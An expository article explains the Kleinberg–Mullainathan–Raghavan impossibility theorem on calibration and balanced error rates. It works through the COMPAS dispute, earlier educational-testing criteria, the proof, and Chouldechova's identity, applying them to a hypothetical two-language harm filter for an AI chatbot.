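# The Kleinberg–Mullainathan–Raghavan impossibility theorem and safety specifications with several criteria

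## Calibration, balanced errors and the dispute over them

The Kleinberg–Mullainathan–Raghavan theorem concerns scores that estimate a probability for each member of two or more groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that no such score can have three commonly wanted properties at once, except in two special cases. They wrote during a public argument over a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending, but the theorem is not specific to crime. Their examples included medical tests and online advertising, and the same definitions fit a filter that screens requests to an AI system for harm.

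### The criteria

Suppose a company puts such a filter in front of its chatbot. The filter gives each request a risk score from 0 to 1, which the company treats as the probability that the request is harmful. Requests that are actually harmful are positive instances, where "positive" means only that they have the property in question. All other requests are negative instances.

The users of this invented filter write in two languages, A and B. Groups are classes of cases between which someone wants to compare the filter's performance. Here the groups are the two languages, but they can also be user populations or deployment settings. A group's base rate is the share of its cases that are positive instances, which here are harmful requests. The base rate is one half for language A and one fifth for language B.

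Calibration within groups holds if, in each language, a share v of the requests with score v are harmful. For example, nine in ten of the requests that score 0.9 are harmful in language A, and the same is true in language B. Kleinberg and colleagues want this condition because, if a score of 0.9 meant nine in ten in one language and six in ten in the other, a human reviewer working from the scores would have a clear incentive to treat the two languages differently. Morgan and Pass (2019), in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making*, modelled a related incentive. Their decision-maker sees both the group and a classifier's output and chooses the action with the best expected result. If the classifier treats like cases alike in both groups, there are decisions in which this person gains by reading the same output differently for different groups, unless the base rates are nearly equal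 or the available information perfectly separates positive from negative instances. Morgan and Pass nonetheless regard calibration as a standard of accuracy more than of fairness.

Calibration alone guarantees little. A filter that scored every request with the base rate of harmful requests in its language would be perfectly calibrated in both languages, but it could not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in either.

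Balance for the negative class holds if harmless requests receive the same average score in every language, and balance for the positive class holds if harmful requests do. The argument for the first is that a harmless user in language A has done nothing to earn more suspicion than a harmless user in language B. The argument for the second is that a dangerous request should not be harder to detect because of its language. Neither condition requires the average over all requests to match, which is a separate criterion called statistical parity. Requests in language A can therefore have a higher average score because more of them are harmful.

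Real filters have failed in both directions. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a multilingual harm filter for which, in an early design, only the harmful training examples were translated. The model learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and it gave a harm score close to 1 to the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". Training on English alone led to the opposite error. In preliminary tests, the model missed harmful prompts much more often in translation than in English.

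With most filters, the company picks a threshold and blocks every request that scores above it. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful requests that it lets through. A filter has equal error rates if both rates are the same in every group. The positive predictive value is the share of blocked requests that are harmful.

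These fractions have different denominators, and much of the dispute described below comes from that difference. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, distinguish errors among cases with a given true outcome from errors among cases with a given prediction. A user with an innocent question cares how often the filter blocks innocent questions, which is the false positive rate. A moderator reviewing blocked requests cares what share of them are harmful, which is the positive predictive value. Balance extends equal error rates to scores. If a filter gives only scores of 0 and 1, the average score of harmless requests is its false positive rate. Positive predictive value is similar to calibration but coarser, because it uses yes-or-no predictions.

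A well-calibrated model can still make many errors, or far more errors of one kind than the other. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested several language models as content moderators on seven safety benchmarks, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. OLMo-2-7B had the smallest calibration error of the five models Hu ranked, but it missed 54% of the harmful items while flagging 10% of the harmless ones. Llama-3.1-8B missed only 8% of the harmful items but flagged 85% of the harmless ones. These results compare models rather than user groups, but they are a reason to measure error rates directly.

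Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that evaluators should measure false positives and false negatives together when they compare languages and dialects. They review research in which classifiers labelled tweets in African American English offensive up to twice as often as other tweets, and in which a widely used model's safeguards failed on under 1% of unsafe prompts in English but on 79% after translation into languages with little training data. Lowering a filter's sensitivity to reduce false positives for speakers of a dialect also reduces their protection. In tests of five open systems in eleven languages, Sabadin and colleagues found that the language a system handled worst could look the most fairly treated if evaluators checked only false positives. This happens because a filter that recognises almost nothing in a language also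 wrongly blocks almost nothing in it.

### The COMPAS dispute

The dispute that prompted the theorem began in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS. COMPAS is a commercial tool from Northpointe (now Equivant) that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Courts consulted it on questions such as whether to release a defendant before trial.

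ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, matched them to criminal records, and counted anyone with a new arrest within two years as a reoffender. A positive instance is therefore a person with a recorded arrest, which is not quite the same as a person who committed a crime. The reporters treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. The figures below come from their counts for black and white defendants with two full years of records.

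| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on the error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled higher-risk, and among people who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely to be labelled low-risk. Northpointe replied that the score was calibrated, meaning that the same fraction of black and white defendants with a given score went on to reoffend (as summarised in Smola and Smola, 2026, *The Pokémon Theorem*). Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp attacked ProPublica's statistics in a rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*.

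ProPublica and Northpointe were both right on the facts. The error rates differ widely between the two groups, while the positive predictive values are close but not identical. Comparing those values at one cut-off is a much rougher test than checking calibration at every score, but Kleinberg and colleagues also accepted that COMPAS met the calibration condition and violated both balance conditions.

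Berk and colleagues constructed an example that isolates the effect of base rates. Of 1,000 women on parole, 500 fail, and an algorithm makes the wrong prediction for 40% of those who fail and 40% of those who succeed, so 60% of its predictions of failure are correct. For the men, they doubled the number who fail, to 1,000 out of 1,500, and changed nothing else. Both error rates stay at 40%, but 75% of the predictions of failure are now correct. The difference in base rates alone makes a prediction of failure more reliable for men than for women. When they retuned the algorithm so that predictions of success were equally reliable for both sexes, the men's false negative rate fell to 20% while the women's stayed at 40%.

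Kleinberg and colleagues at first hoped to fix COMPAS, he recalled in ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. After working through the data, they concluded that nobody could, and three other groups of scholars independently concluded the same. One of those scholars, Alexandra Chouldechova, reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often about black and white defendants. The positive predictive value stayed at 59% for white defendants but rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants, so the gap in what a high-risk label meant grew from four points to ten. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2016) stressed that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. We therefore cannot decide from the figures in the table which complaint should have carried more weight.

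### Earlier conflicts in educational testing

Researchers who studied tests for college admission and hiring had run into the same difficulty decades before. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces their work to the years after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, when people began to ask whether standard tests discriminated against black applicants. In 1966 T. Anne Cleary defined a test as biased if the line that predicts later grades from test scores is consistently too high or too low for members of some group. This definition is similar to calibration, since a given score on an unbiased test predicts the same performance whoever earned it. In 1971 R. L. Thorndike proposed instead that a fair procedure selects people from each group in proportion to the share of the group who would succeed.

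R. B. Darlington put these ideas into a common notation the same year. Write r(group, score) for the correlation between group membership and test score, and likewise for the other pairs. Darlington's versions of the criteria are then:

- Cleary: r(group, score) = r(group, performance) ÷ r(score, performance)
- Thorndike: r(group, score) = r(group, performance)
- a further criterion, under which group has no effect on score once performance is fixed: r(group, score) = r(group, performance) × r(score, performance)

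Cleary's and Thorndike's equations can both hold only if the test predicts performance perfectly (r(score, performance) = 1) or performance is unrelated to group (r(group, performance) = 0). These are the two exceptions in the 2016 theorem, and in both the further criterion also holds. The match with modern criteria is exact only when the variables follow a normal distribution. Cleary's equation then means that people with the same score have the same distribution of performance in every group, and the further criterion means that people who perform equally have the same distribution of scores in every group.

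A hypothetical case in Cole's *Bias in Selection* shows how much the choice of rule can change who is admitted. In it, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. A given test score predicts the same performance in both groups, but 31% of the minority applicants and 50% of the majority applicants could succeed. A single cut-off, which satisfies Cleary's criterion, admits 4.5% of the minority applicants and 23.9% of the majority. Cole preferred a rule of equal opportunity, under which applicants who could succeed have the same chance of selection in either group. That rule needs a lower cut-off for the minority and admits 16.4% of its applicants, and potentially successful applicants from either group have a 32% chance of selection.

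In 1976 Petersen and Novick considered equal rates of both kinds of error, and equal predictive values. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that work on quantitative definitions of test fairness largely stopped soon afterwards. In 2001 Cole wrote that the field had never agreed on a method for deciding whether a test is fair.

### The theorem and safety specifications

Kleinberg and colleagues generalized the conflict from the correlations in Darlington's argument to any set of probability estimates, whether a computer or a judge produces them. If a risk score is calibrated within groups and balanced for both the positive and the negative class, either the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly, with a 1 for every positive instance and a 0 for every negative one.

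Requirements of this kind now appear in AI safety. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports tests of two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, and its first stated question was whether safeguards hold across languages. Sabadin and colleagues want evaluators to report the gap between the best- and worst-served language communities as a headline result. A safety specification, meaning a written set of measurable requirements that an AI system must meet, could easily combine such demands. For the two-language filter, it might require that a score of 0.9 mean the same thing in both languages, that harmless users face the same risk of being blocked, and that the filter catch harmful requests equally well. Each requirement is reasonable, and a committee could adopt all three without noticing any conflict. If the theorem applies to specifications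 like this one, a developer who accepts all the criteria has promised something no filter can deliver. But the wording of the criteria and the conditions in which AI systems run may make it possible to meet them all.

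## The theorem and its proof

### The model

Kleinberg and colleagues prove their theorem in a simple model. Each case has a feature vector, σ, which contains all the information available about it. For a request to a chatbot, this might be the wording and the history of the account. Many requests can share a feature vector. Some of them may be harmful and others harmless, but no filter can tell them apart because it has no other information about them. The model also includes p(σ), the share of positive instances among the cases with feature vector σ.

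Each case also belongs to one of two groups, although the argument extends easily to more. A feature vector can be more common in one group than in the other, but p(σ) must be the same in both. This still allows the same kind of request to be harmful more often in one language than in another, because the feature vector can include the language.

A scoring rule sorts cases into bins and gives each bin b a score v(b), which is used as the probability for every case in that bin. The two-language filter has two bins, with scores of 0.9 and 0.1. The rule may also randomise, so let X(σ, b) be the fraction of cases with feature vector σ that it sends to bin b. If it sends 30% of these cases to one bin and 70% to another, we should expect the harmful and harmless cases each to split in those proportions, because they all have the same feature vector. A deterministic rule is the special case in which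 every X(σ, b) is 0 or 1, so a theorem that covers randomised rules also covers deterministic ones.

The model assumes that whoever designs the rule knows p(σ) exactly, whereas real developers estimate these shares from labelled examples and make errors. This assumption strengthens an impossibility result, because if no rule can meet the three conditions even when its designer knows the true shares, then no rule based on estimates can meet them either. A developer therefore cannot remove the conflict by estimating the same shares more precisely. New features may help, because they can divide a mixed set of requests into sets that are closer to entirely harmful or entirely harmless.

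### The statement

The theorem is that a scoring rule in this model can meet all three conditions only if the two groups have equal base rates or perfect prediction is possible, meaning that p(σ) is 0 or 1 for every feature vector.

All three conditions can hold in both situations. If every p(σ) is 0 or 1, the rule can give each case its true outcome as a score. If the base rates are equal, the rule can put everyone in a single bin and use the common base rate as the score. This second rule is calibrated, and it is balanced because every case has the same score, but it is useless as a filter.

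Equal base rates do not guarantee that a rule more useful than the single bin exists. The most accurate calibrated rule gives each feature vector its own bin, with p(σ) as the score. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this rule may still violate the balance conditions. If it does, a developer can meet all three conditions only by giving up accuracy. Kleinberg says in his lecture slides *On Algorithms and Fairness* that if the rule is not allowed to randomise, it is computationally hard even to determine whether any alternative to the single bin exists.

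### The proof

Take one group and one bin. If 250 requests in language B score 0.9, their scores add up to 225, and calibration requires that 225 of them be harmful. The total score in a bin therefore equals the number of positive instances in it. In symbols, if n(σ) is the number of the group's cases with feature vector σ, calibration requires for every bin b that

v(b) × Σ n(σ) X(σ, b) = Σ n(σ) p(σ) X(σ, b),

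where both sums run over all feature vectors. The left side is the total score in the bin and the right side is the expected number of positive instances.

We now add these equations over all the bins. Every case goes to some bin, so the fractions X(σ, b) for a given feature vector add up to 1, and the right side becomes Σ n(σ) p(σ), the number of positive instances in the group. A calibrated rule thus gives each group a total score equal to its number of positive instances. Dividing by the size of the group gives an average score equal to the group's base rate, m.

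This average combines two others. Let x be the average score of the group's negative instances and y the average score of its positive instances. Negative instances make up a share 1 − m of the group and positive instances a share m, so

(1 − m)x + my = m.

For a given base rate, this equation describes a line in the plane of x and y. Calibration alone puts each group somewhere on its own line. The two balance conditions add that x and y are the same in both groups, so a single point (x, y) must lie on both lines. (This assumes that both base rates are strictly between 0 and 1. A language with no harmful requests has no average score for them.)

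To see where the lines meet, rearrange the equation:

x = (1 − y) × m/(1 − m).

The factor m/(1 − m) is the odds that a case in the group is a positive instance. Every line passes through the point x = 0, y = 1, whatever the odds. If the base rates differ, the odds differ too, so the lines have different slopes and meet nowhere else. If the base rates are equal, the lines coincide and any point on the shared line satisfies both equations. (The informal overview in the 2016 paper says that any choice of x and y will then do, which is slightly too generous.)

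The last step is to show that x = 0 and y = 1 imply perfect prediction. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so negative instances can average 0 only if they all score 0, and positive instances can average 1 only if they all score 1. Suppose some feature vector σ had both positive and negative instances. The rule assigns bins using only the feature vector, so it would send both kinds to the same bins in the same proportions. But the negative instances must all be in bins with score 0 and the positive ones in bins with score 1. This is a contradiction, so p(σ) is 0 or 1 for every feature vector that occurs, which completes the proof.

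This argument proves slightly more than the theorem, whose conclusion is only that perfect prediction must be possible. Smola and Smola state the stronger result that the score itself must equal the outcome. A filter might have enough information to classify every request correctly and still give cautious scores such as 0.95 and 0.05. If the base rates differ, such a filter violates at least one of the three conditions.

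The proof also needs only one part of calibration, that each group's average score equals its base rate. This is much weaker than requiring every score to be accurate. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) show that an even weaker requirement, base rate tracking, leads to the same conflict. Base rate tracking allows the average score to be too high or too low by the same amount in both groups.

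The reason follows from a short argument similar to the one Smola and Smola use. A group's average score is x + m(y − x). If x and y are the same in both groups, a difference of 0.3 in base rates produces a difference of 0.3 × (y − x) in average scores. Base rate tracking requires that difference to be the full 0.3, so y − x must be 1, which is possible only if x = 0 and y = 1. An imperfect score separates harmful from harmless requests by less than 1 on average, so it cannot reflect the whole difference in base rates unless it gives harmful requests, or harmless ones, different average scores in the two languages.

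### The two-language filter

The filter handles 2,000 requests in each language, and its scores are calibrated in both.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests scoring 0.9 | 1,000 (900 harmful) | 250 (225 harmful) |
| Requests scoring 0.1 | 1,000 (100 harmful) | 1,750 (175 harmful) |
| All harmful requests | 1,000 | 400 |
| Average score of harmful requests | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Average score of harmless requests | 0.18 | 0.1125 |

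In language A, 900 harmful requests score 0.9 and 100 score 0.1, so their scores total 810 + 10 = 820 and average 0.82. In language B, the scores of the 400 harmful requests total 202.5 + 17.5 = 220 and average 0.55. The same calculation for harmless requests gives averages of 180 ÷ 1,000 = 0.18 in A and 180 ÷ 1,600 = 0.1125 in B. The filter violates both balance conditions, even though a score of 0.9 means the same thing in both languages.

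Both languages are on their lines, as the proof requires:

- Language A: 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.5
- Language B: 0.8 × 0.1125 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.2

If language B had the same average scores as language A for harmless and harmful requests, its overall average would be 0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.82 = 0.308. Only 20% of B's requests are harmful, so its scores would be too high on average.

The difference comes from the sizes of the bins. Most requests in B are in the low bin, where one tenth of requests are harmful. The low bin therefore contains 175 of the 400 harmful requests in B, but only 100 of the 1,000 in A. These 175 requests lower the average score of harmful requests in B. The company cannot raise only their scores, because the filter cannot distinguish them from the 1,575 harmless requests in the same bin.

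*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) makes the lines easier to compare by plotting the average score of negative instances, x, on the horizontal axis and the amount by which the average score of positive instances falls short of 1, 1 − y, on the vertical axis. Both numbers measure error, so a perfect score is at the origin. Every calibrated score for a group lies on a straight line through the origin with slope (1 − m)/m, which is 1 for language A and 4 for language B. The filter is at (0.18, 0.18) in A and at (0.1125, 0.45) in B. The score that gives every request the language's base rate is at the far end of each line. More accurate calibrated scores are closer to the origin, so within one language both kinds of error shrink together. But improving the filter in either language only moves it along that language's line, and the two lines meet only at the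 origin.

We can also see the conflict by starting from the errors. Suppose a harmful request is as likely to score 0.9 in language A as in language B, and so is a harmless one. A score of 0.9 is then equally strong evidence of harm in both languages. But the odds of harm before seeing the score are 1 to 1 in A and 1 to 4 in B. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing it are four times as high in A as in B, so 0.9 cannot be the right probability of harm in both. Only scores of 0 and 1 avoid this, because a certainty does not depend on the base rate. This argument assumes that harmful requests have the same distribution of scores in both languages, and that harmless requests do too. The 2016 theorem requires only that the averages be the same.

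### What the theorem does not depend on

The proof assumes nothing about the source of the scores, which could be a language model, a list of banned words or a panel of human moderators. Kleinberg stresses in his slides that the theorem is about which averages can be equal at the same time, not about computing power or the power to draw inferences. A larger model may have smaller errors, but the theorem still applies unless the model makes no errors at all.

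The theorem also holds whether or not the score uses the group, so a developer can't avoid it by hiding the language from the filter, or by giving the filter the language so that it can correct for it. To cover scores that use the group, Kleinberg and colleagues split every feature vector into two, one for each group. A rule can then treat the groups differently in any way and still fit the model, so the proof applies unchanged.

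The theorem also applies regardless of the data's source, because it takes the features, outcomes and groups as given. The outcomes could be arrest records or people's judgments about whether requests are harmful. If these labels are biased, the theorem applies to the biased labels. Correcting them may change the base rates, but the criteria still conflict unless the corrected rates are equal across groups or the score predicts the corrected labels perfectly.

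Elzayn and Goldin (2026) give another proof in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, deriving the theorem from an equation that also measures partial violations. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

### Giving up one condition

A developer who gives up calibration can always satisfy both balance conditions. A constant score satisfies them trivially, but there are more useful solutions. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, show how to adjust an existing score or classifier so that both error rates are equal across groups. For yes-or-no predictions, this is the same as satisfying both balance conditions. Their method sets a separate threshold for each group and, where necessary, chooses at random between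 thresholds. It selects the adjustment with the lowest expected loss among those that equalise the error rates. The company does not have to retrain the model, but the filter needs the language of each request as an input.

A developer can sometimes keep calibration and one balance condition by giving up the other. This is not possible if the filter's only input is the language of a request. Its only calibrated scores are then the base rates, 0.5 in A and 0.2 in B, so harmful requests have different average scores in the two languages, and so do harmless requests.

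Pleiss and colleagues worked out when the combination is possible. Their method starts with calibrated scores for both groups, then makes one group's scores less informative by replacing a random sample of them with that group's base rate. The scores remain calibrated because the sample contains positive instances at the base rate. As the sample grows, the group moves along its line away from the origin, until every case has the base rate as its score. If the developer cannot make the other group's scores more accurate, the method works only when the target average lies within the range covered by this movement.

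The company could make the two-language filter satisfy either balance condition. It could replace scores in A until the average for harmful requests fell from 0.82 to language B's 0.55, since replacing them all would lower it to 0.5. Or it could replace scores in B until the average for harmless requests rose from 0.1125 to language A's 0.18, since replacing them all would raise it to 0.2. Both targets are close to these limits, so the company would have to discard most of the filter's information in one language. Either change would also widen the gap between the languages in the other average. For example, replacing scores in A raises the average for harmless requests there, which was already higher than in B.

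Pleiss and colleagues tried to equalise the average scores of people who did not reoffend in the COMPAS data, but found that they could not do so without giving up calibration or improving the original scores. One group's scores would have had to be worse than simply giving everyone in the group its base rate. They also object to the method where it does work, because it helps nobody in the less accurately scored group and withholds information about randomly chosen people in the other. They nonetheless prove that no other calibrated solution has lower error, given the accuracy of the original scores. Any two of the three conditions are therefore logically compatible, but a developer who chooses calibration and one balance condition may not have good enough information to satisfy both.

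### Equal averages over whole groups

The balance conditions are easy to confuse with statistical parity, a separate requirement that the average score over all requests be the same for each language. Calibration alone rules out parity when base rates differ, because it requires each language's average score to equal its base rate.

Parity also conflicts with the two balance conditions, even without calibration. Balance requires the average score of harmless requests, x, and the average score of harmful requests, y, to be the same in both languages. If a fraction m of a language's requests are harmful, its overall average score is x + m(y − x). Parity requires this overall average to be the same in both languages. When the base rates differ, that is possible only if x = y, meaning harmful and harmless requests have the same average score. Kleinberg and colleagues describe parity and balance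 as inconsistent when base rates differ, but a constant score satisfies both.

Hardt and colleagues criticise parity on two grounds. First, a company could satisfy it by blocking harmful requests in one language and the same percentage of requests, chosen carelessly, in the other. Second, parity rules out perfect prediction when base rates differ. A filter that scored every harmful request 1 and every harmless request 0 would meet both balance conditions but fail parity, because half the requests in A and a fifth of those in B are harmful.

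## From scores to yes-or-no decisions

Most safety systems end in a decision to block or allow. Chatbot users, for example, usually see whether the filter let their request through, not a risk score. The 2016 theorem concerns scores, so it does not settle what error rates the resulting decisions can have. Chouldechova derived the corresponding result for decisions in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, using an equation that follows from counting alone.

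### Chouldechova's identity

A filter that blocks or allows every request divides a group's requests into four kinds:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | true positives (TP) | false positives (FP) |
| Allowed | false negatives (FN) | true negatives (TN) |

Let p be the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate. Three ratios follow from the table:

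- p/(1 − p) = (TP + FN)/(FP + TN), the number of harmful requests divided by the number of harmless ones
- (1 − PPV)/PPV = FP/TP, the number of wrong blocks divided by the number of correct ones
- 1 − FNR = TP/(TP + FN), the share of harmful requests that the filter blocks

If we multiply the three together, TP and TP + FN cancel. What remains is FP/(FP + TN), which is the false positive rate. Therefore

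FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

The equation holds in any group that has both harmful and harmless requests, as long as the filter blocks at least one harmful request. If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are the same for both, so the false positive rate is proportional to the odds p/(1 − p). If the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too, unless both are zero.

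That exception covers more than perfect prediction. A filter that never blocks a harmless request has a positive predictive value of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in every language, and it can miss the same share of harmful requests in each. A filter that blocked only exact copies of known malware might come close to this. Smola and Smola give the exact conditions: when base rates differ, equal error rates and equal positive predictive values are compatible only if the decision has no false positives or no true positives.

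The exception disappears if the specification also covers the requests that the filter allows. Swapping the roles of blocked and allowed requests in the derivation shows that, with equal error rates, the share of allowed requests that are harmful also depends on the base rate, unless the filter misses nothing. A filter that meets both demands must therefore make no errors of either kind. (A filter that is wrong every time also qualifies, but nobody would want it.)

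The identity also helps explain the COMPAS figures. In the Broward County data, the odds of rearrest were about 1.04 for black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. Even with equal positive predictive values and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual ratio was nearly 2, mainly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the black defendants who reoffended. Some critics of ProPublica thought its cut-off was too low and preferred to count only scores above 7 as high-risk. Chouldechova found large gaps in the error rates at that cut-off too.

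These gaps matter most when a decision carries a penalty. Chouldechova considered a policy under which defendants labelled high-risk receive the maximum sentence and all others the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the two groups' average sentences then differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum sentences. Likewise, if a company suspended the account behind every blocked request, the filter's gap in false positive rates would become a gap in how often harmless users are suspended.

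### The filter at a common threshold

Suppose the company blocks every request that scores 0.9 and allows every request that scores 0.1.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 900 | 225 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 100 | 25 |
| Harmful requests allowed | 100 | 175 |
| Harmless requests allowed | 900 | 1,575 |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 1.6% |
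| False negative rate | 10% | 43.75% |

A moderator who reviews blocked requests finds that, in each language, nine in ten are harmful. But a harmless request is more than six times as likely to be blocked in A as in B. A harmful request is more than four times as likely to get through in B as in A, so someone who wanted to misuse the chatbot would do better to write in B.

The identity gives these same false positive rates. The factor (1 − PPV)/PPV is 1/9 in both languages, so the rate is 1 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 10% in A and 1/4 × 1/9 × 0.5625 ≈ 1.6% in B.

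Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, compares groups on another measure, the number of flagged cases divided by the number of positive instances. The filter blocks 1,000 requests in A, which contains 1,000 harmful ones, but only 250 in B, which contains 400. COMPAS shows a similar pattern. It labelled 58.8% of black defendants high-risk, while 51.4% of all black defendants reoffended. For white defendants, the figures were 34.8% and 39.3%. Miconi proves that if base rates differ, any fallible predictor with equal error rates, human or algorithmic, must have unequal ratios of this kind. A developer can still choose which individual measures to equalise. The ratio equals (1 − FNR)/PPV, so it is the same in every group if the false negative rate and positive predictive value are, but the false positive rate must then vary.

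### Equal evidence and different priors

Rearranging the identity turns it into Bayes' rule:

PPV/(1 − PPV) = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − FNR)/FPR].

The left side is the odds that a blocked request is harmful. The first factor on the right is the odds before the filter examines the request, and the second measures how strongly a block indicates harm. If the filter is nine times as likely to block a harmful request as a harmless one, a block multiplies the odds that the request is harmful by nine.

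Equal error rates make a block equally strong evidence of harm in both languages. Suppose that both error rates were 10% in A and in B. A block would then multiply the odds that a request is harmful by 0.9/0.1 = 9 in each language. In A, the odds would rise from 1:1 to 9:1, a probability of 90%. In B, they would rise from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of about 69%. The filter would block 360 harmful and 160 harmless requests in B, so nearly a third of its 520 blocks there would be mistakes, even though harmless users would face the same risk of a block in both languages.

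For a blocked request to have a 90% chance of being harmful in both languages, a block must be stronger evidence of harm in B, where harmful requests are rarer. With the actual filter, a block multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by 9 in A and by 0.5625/0.015625 = 36 in B, which exactly offsets B's four times lower prior odds. The filter achieves this by blocking very few harmless requests in B, but it also misses many of the harmful ones.

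At the other extreme, a decision can have equal error rates across groups and provide no evidence. Carnegie Mellon University's *Algorithmic Fairness (Lecture 15)* (2021) describes a judge who rolls a 20-sided die and detains a defendant only if it lands on 1. The false positive rate is 5% and the false negative rate is 95% in every group. Detention multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.05 = 1, so the positive predictive value in each group equals its base rate.

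### When calibration gives equal predictive values

The two-language filter has equal positive predictive values because every blocked request has the same score. Most filters give many different scores, and calibration then doesn't guarantee equal positive predictive values. The positive predictive value of a calibrated score is the average score of the cases above the threshold. According to Carnegie Mellon University's notes, this average is the same across groups if the scores above the threshold have the same distribution in each. If blocked requests in one language mostly scored just above the threshold while those in the other mostly scored near 1, the positive predictive values would differ even though the scores were calibrated.

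Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, looked for the most accurate decisions whose predictive values are equal across groups, both among flagged cases and among the rest. In general this requires different rules for different groups, and sometimes random choices for cases near a threshold. On the COMPAS data, the best solution was very close to flagging white defendants with scores of 7 or more and all other defendants with scores of 6 or more. The constraint lowered accuracy only slightly, from 68.1% to 67.7%, but a court would have had to treat two people with a score of 6 differently because of their race.

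A specification that requires calibrated scores therefore does not automatically require blocks to be equally reliable. If the company wants both, the specification must state both requirements, and the company must check the decisions separately from the scores.

### One error constraint but not two

Pleiss and colleagues show how much error balance is still possible when scores must stay calibrated, for a broad class of constraints. Each constraint requires a weighted sum of two errors to be equal across groups. The first error is the average score of negative instances, and the second is the amount by which the average score of positive instances falls short of 1. Putting all the weight on one error gives one of the balance conditions. A developer who considers a missed harmful request three times as bad as a false alarm can instead give the second error three times the weight of the first.

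"On Fairness and Calibration" (Pleiss et al., 2017) proves that a calibrated score can satisfy one constraint equalizing errors across groups, but that if base rates differ, only a perfect score can satisfy two different ones. The 2016 theorem is the special case where the two constraints are the balance conditions. In that case, the lines showing each group's possible error rates meet only at a perfect score.

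Pleiss and colleagues satisfy a single constraint with the method already described, which replaces randomly chosen scores in the lower-cost group with that group's base rate. The share of scores to replace is the gap between the two groups' costs divided by how much the lower cost would rise if every score were replaced.

This can destroy a lot of information. In the two-language filter, the company would have to replace (0.82 − 0.55)/(0.82 − 0.5), or about 84%, of the scores in A to bring the average score of A's harmful requests down to B's.

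The decisions would worsen even more than one would expect from the average scores. If the company kept blocking only requests that scored 0.9, it would catch about 141 of the 1,000 harmful requests in A, instead of 900. The false negative rate in A would rise from 10% to 86%, compared with 44% in B. The gap between the two false negative rates would be wider than before, even though harmful requests would have the same average score in both languages.

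Pleiss and colleagues tested the method on real data. When predicting whether people earned more than $50,000, they equalised the average shortfall for high earners between women and men, but this increased total error and widened the gap in the other error. In a heart-disease task that weighted missed cases three times as heavily as false alarms, the weighted error was already nearly equal for middle-aged and older adults, so the method changed little. The two groups still had different mixtures of missed cases and false alarms.

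No other calibrated method makes fewer errors, so a less arbitrary one could only redistribute the harm. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that in practice it may be better to choose either calibration or an error constraint than to pursue weakened versions of both. Where one group has worse scores, they consider better data or more informative features for that group the most meaningful remedy.

### Calibrated scores and equal-error decisions

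Pleiss and colleagues require the score to be calibrated and to have equal error rates. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, instead require the score to be calibrated and the yes-or-no decision to have equal error rates. They show that this is often possible even when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

In their model, a developer supplies scores to a decision-maker who wants to minimise the harm from errors. Because the scores are calibrated in each group, the decision-maker has no reason to consider the group and applies one cut-off, c, to everyone. The value of c depends on how bad a false positive is compared with a false negative. If they are equally bad, c is 0.5. The developer has to design the scores so that this cut-off produces equal error rates across groups.

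Reich and Vijaykumar first ask which decisions can come from comparing calibrated scores with c. They find two requirements, which must hold in every group:

- among the blocked requests, at least a share c are harmful;
- among the allowed requests, less than a share c are harmful.

Both requirements are necessary because the average of a set of calibrated scores equals the share of harmful requests in the set. All blocked requests score at least c, so at least a share c of them must be harmful, and the same reasoning applies to allowed requests. The requirements are also sufficient. If a set of decisions meets them, the developer can give each blocked request a score equal to the share of blocked requests in its language that are harmful, and score allowed requests the same way. These scores are calibrated and fall on the correct sides of c.

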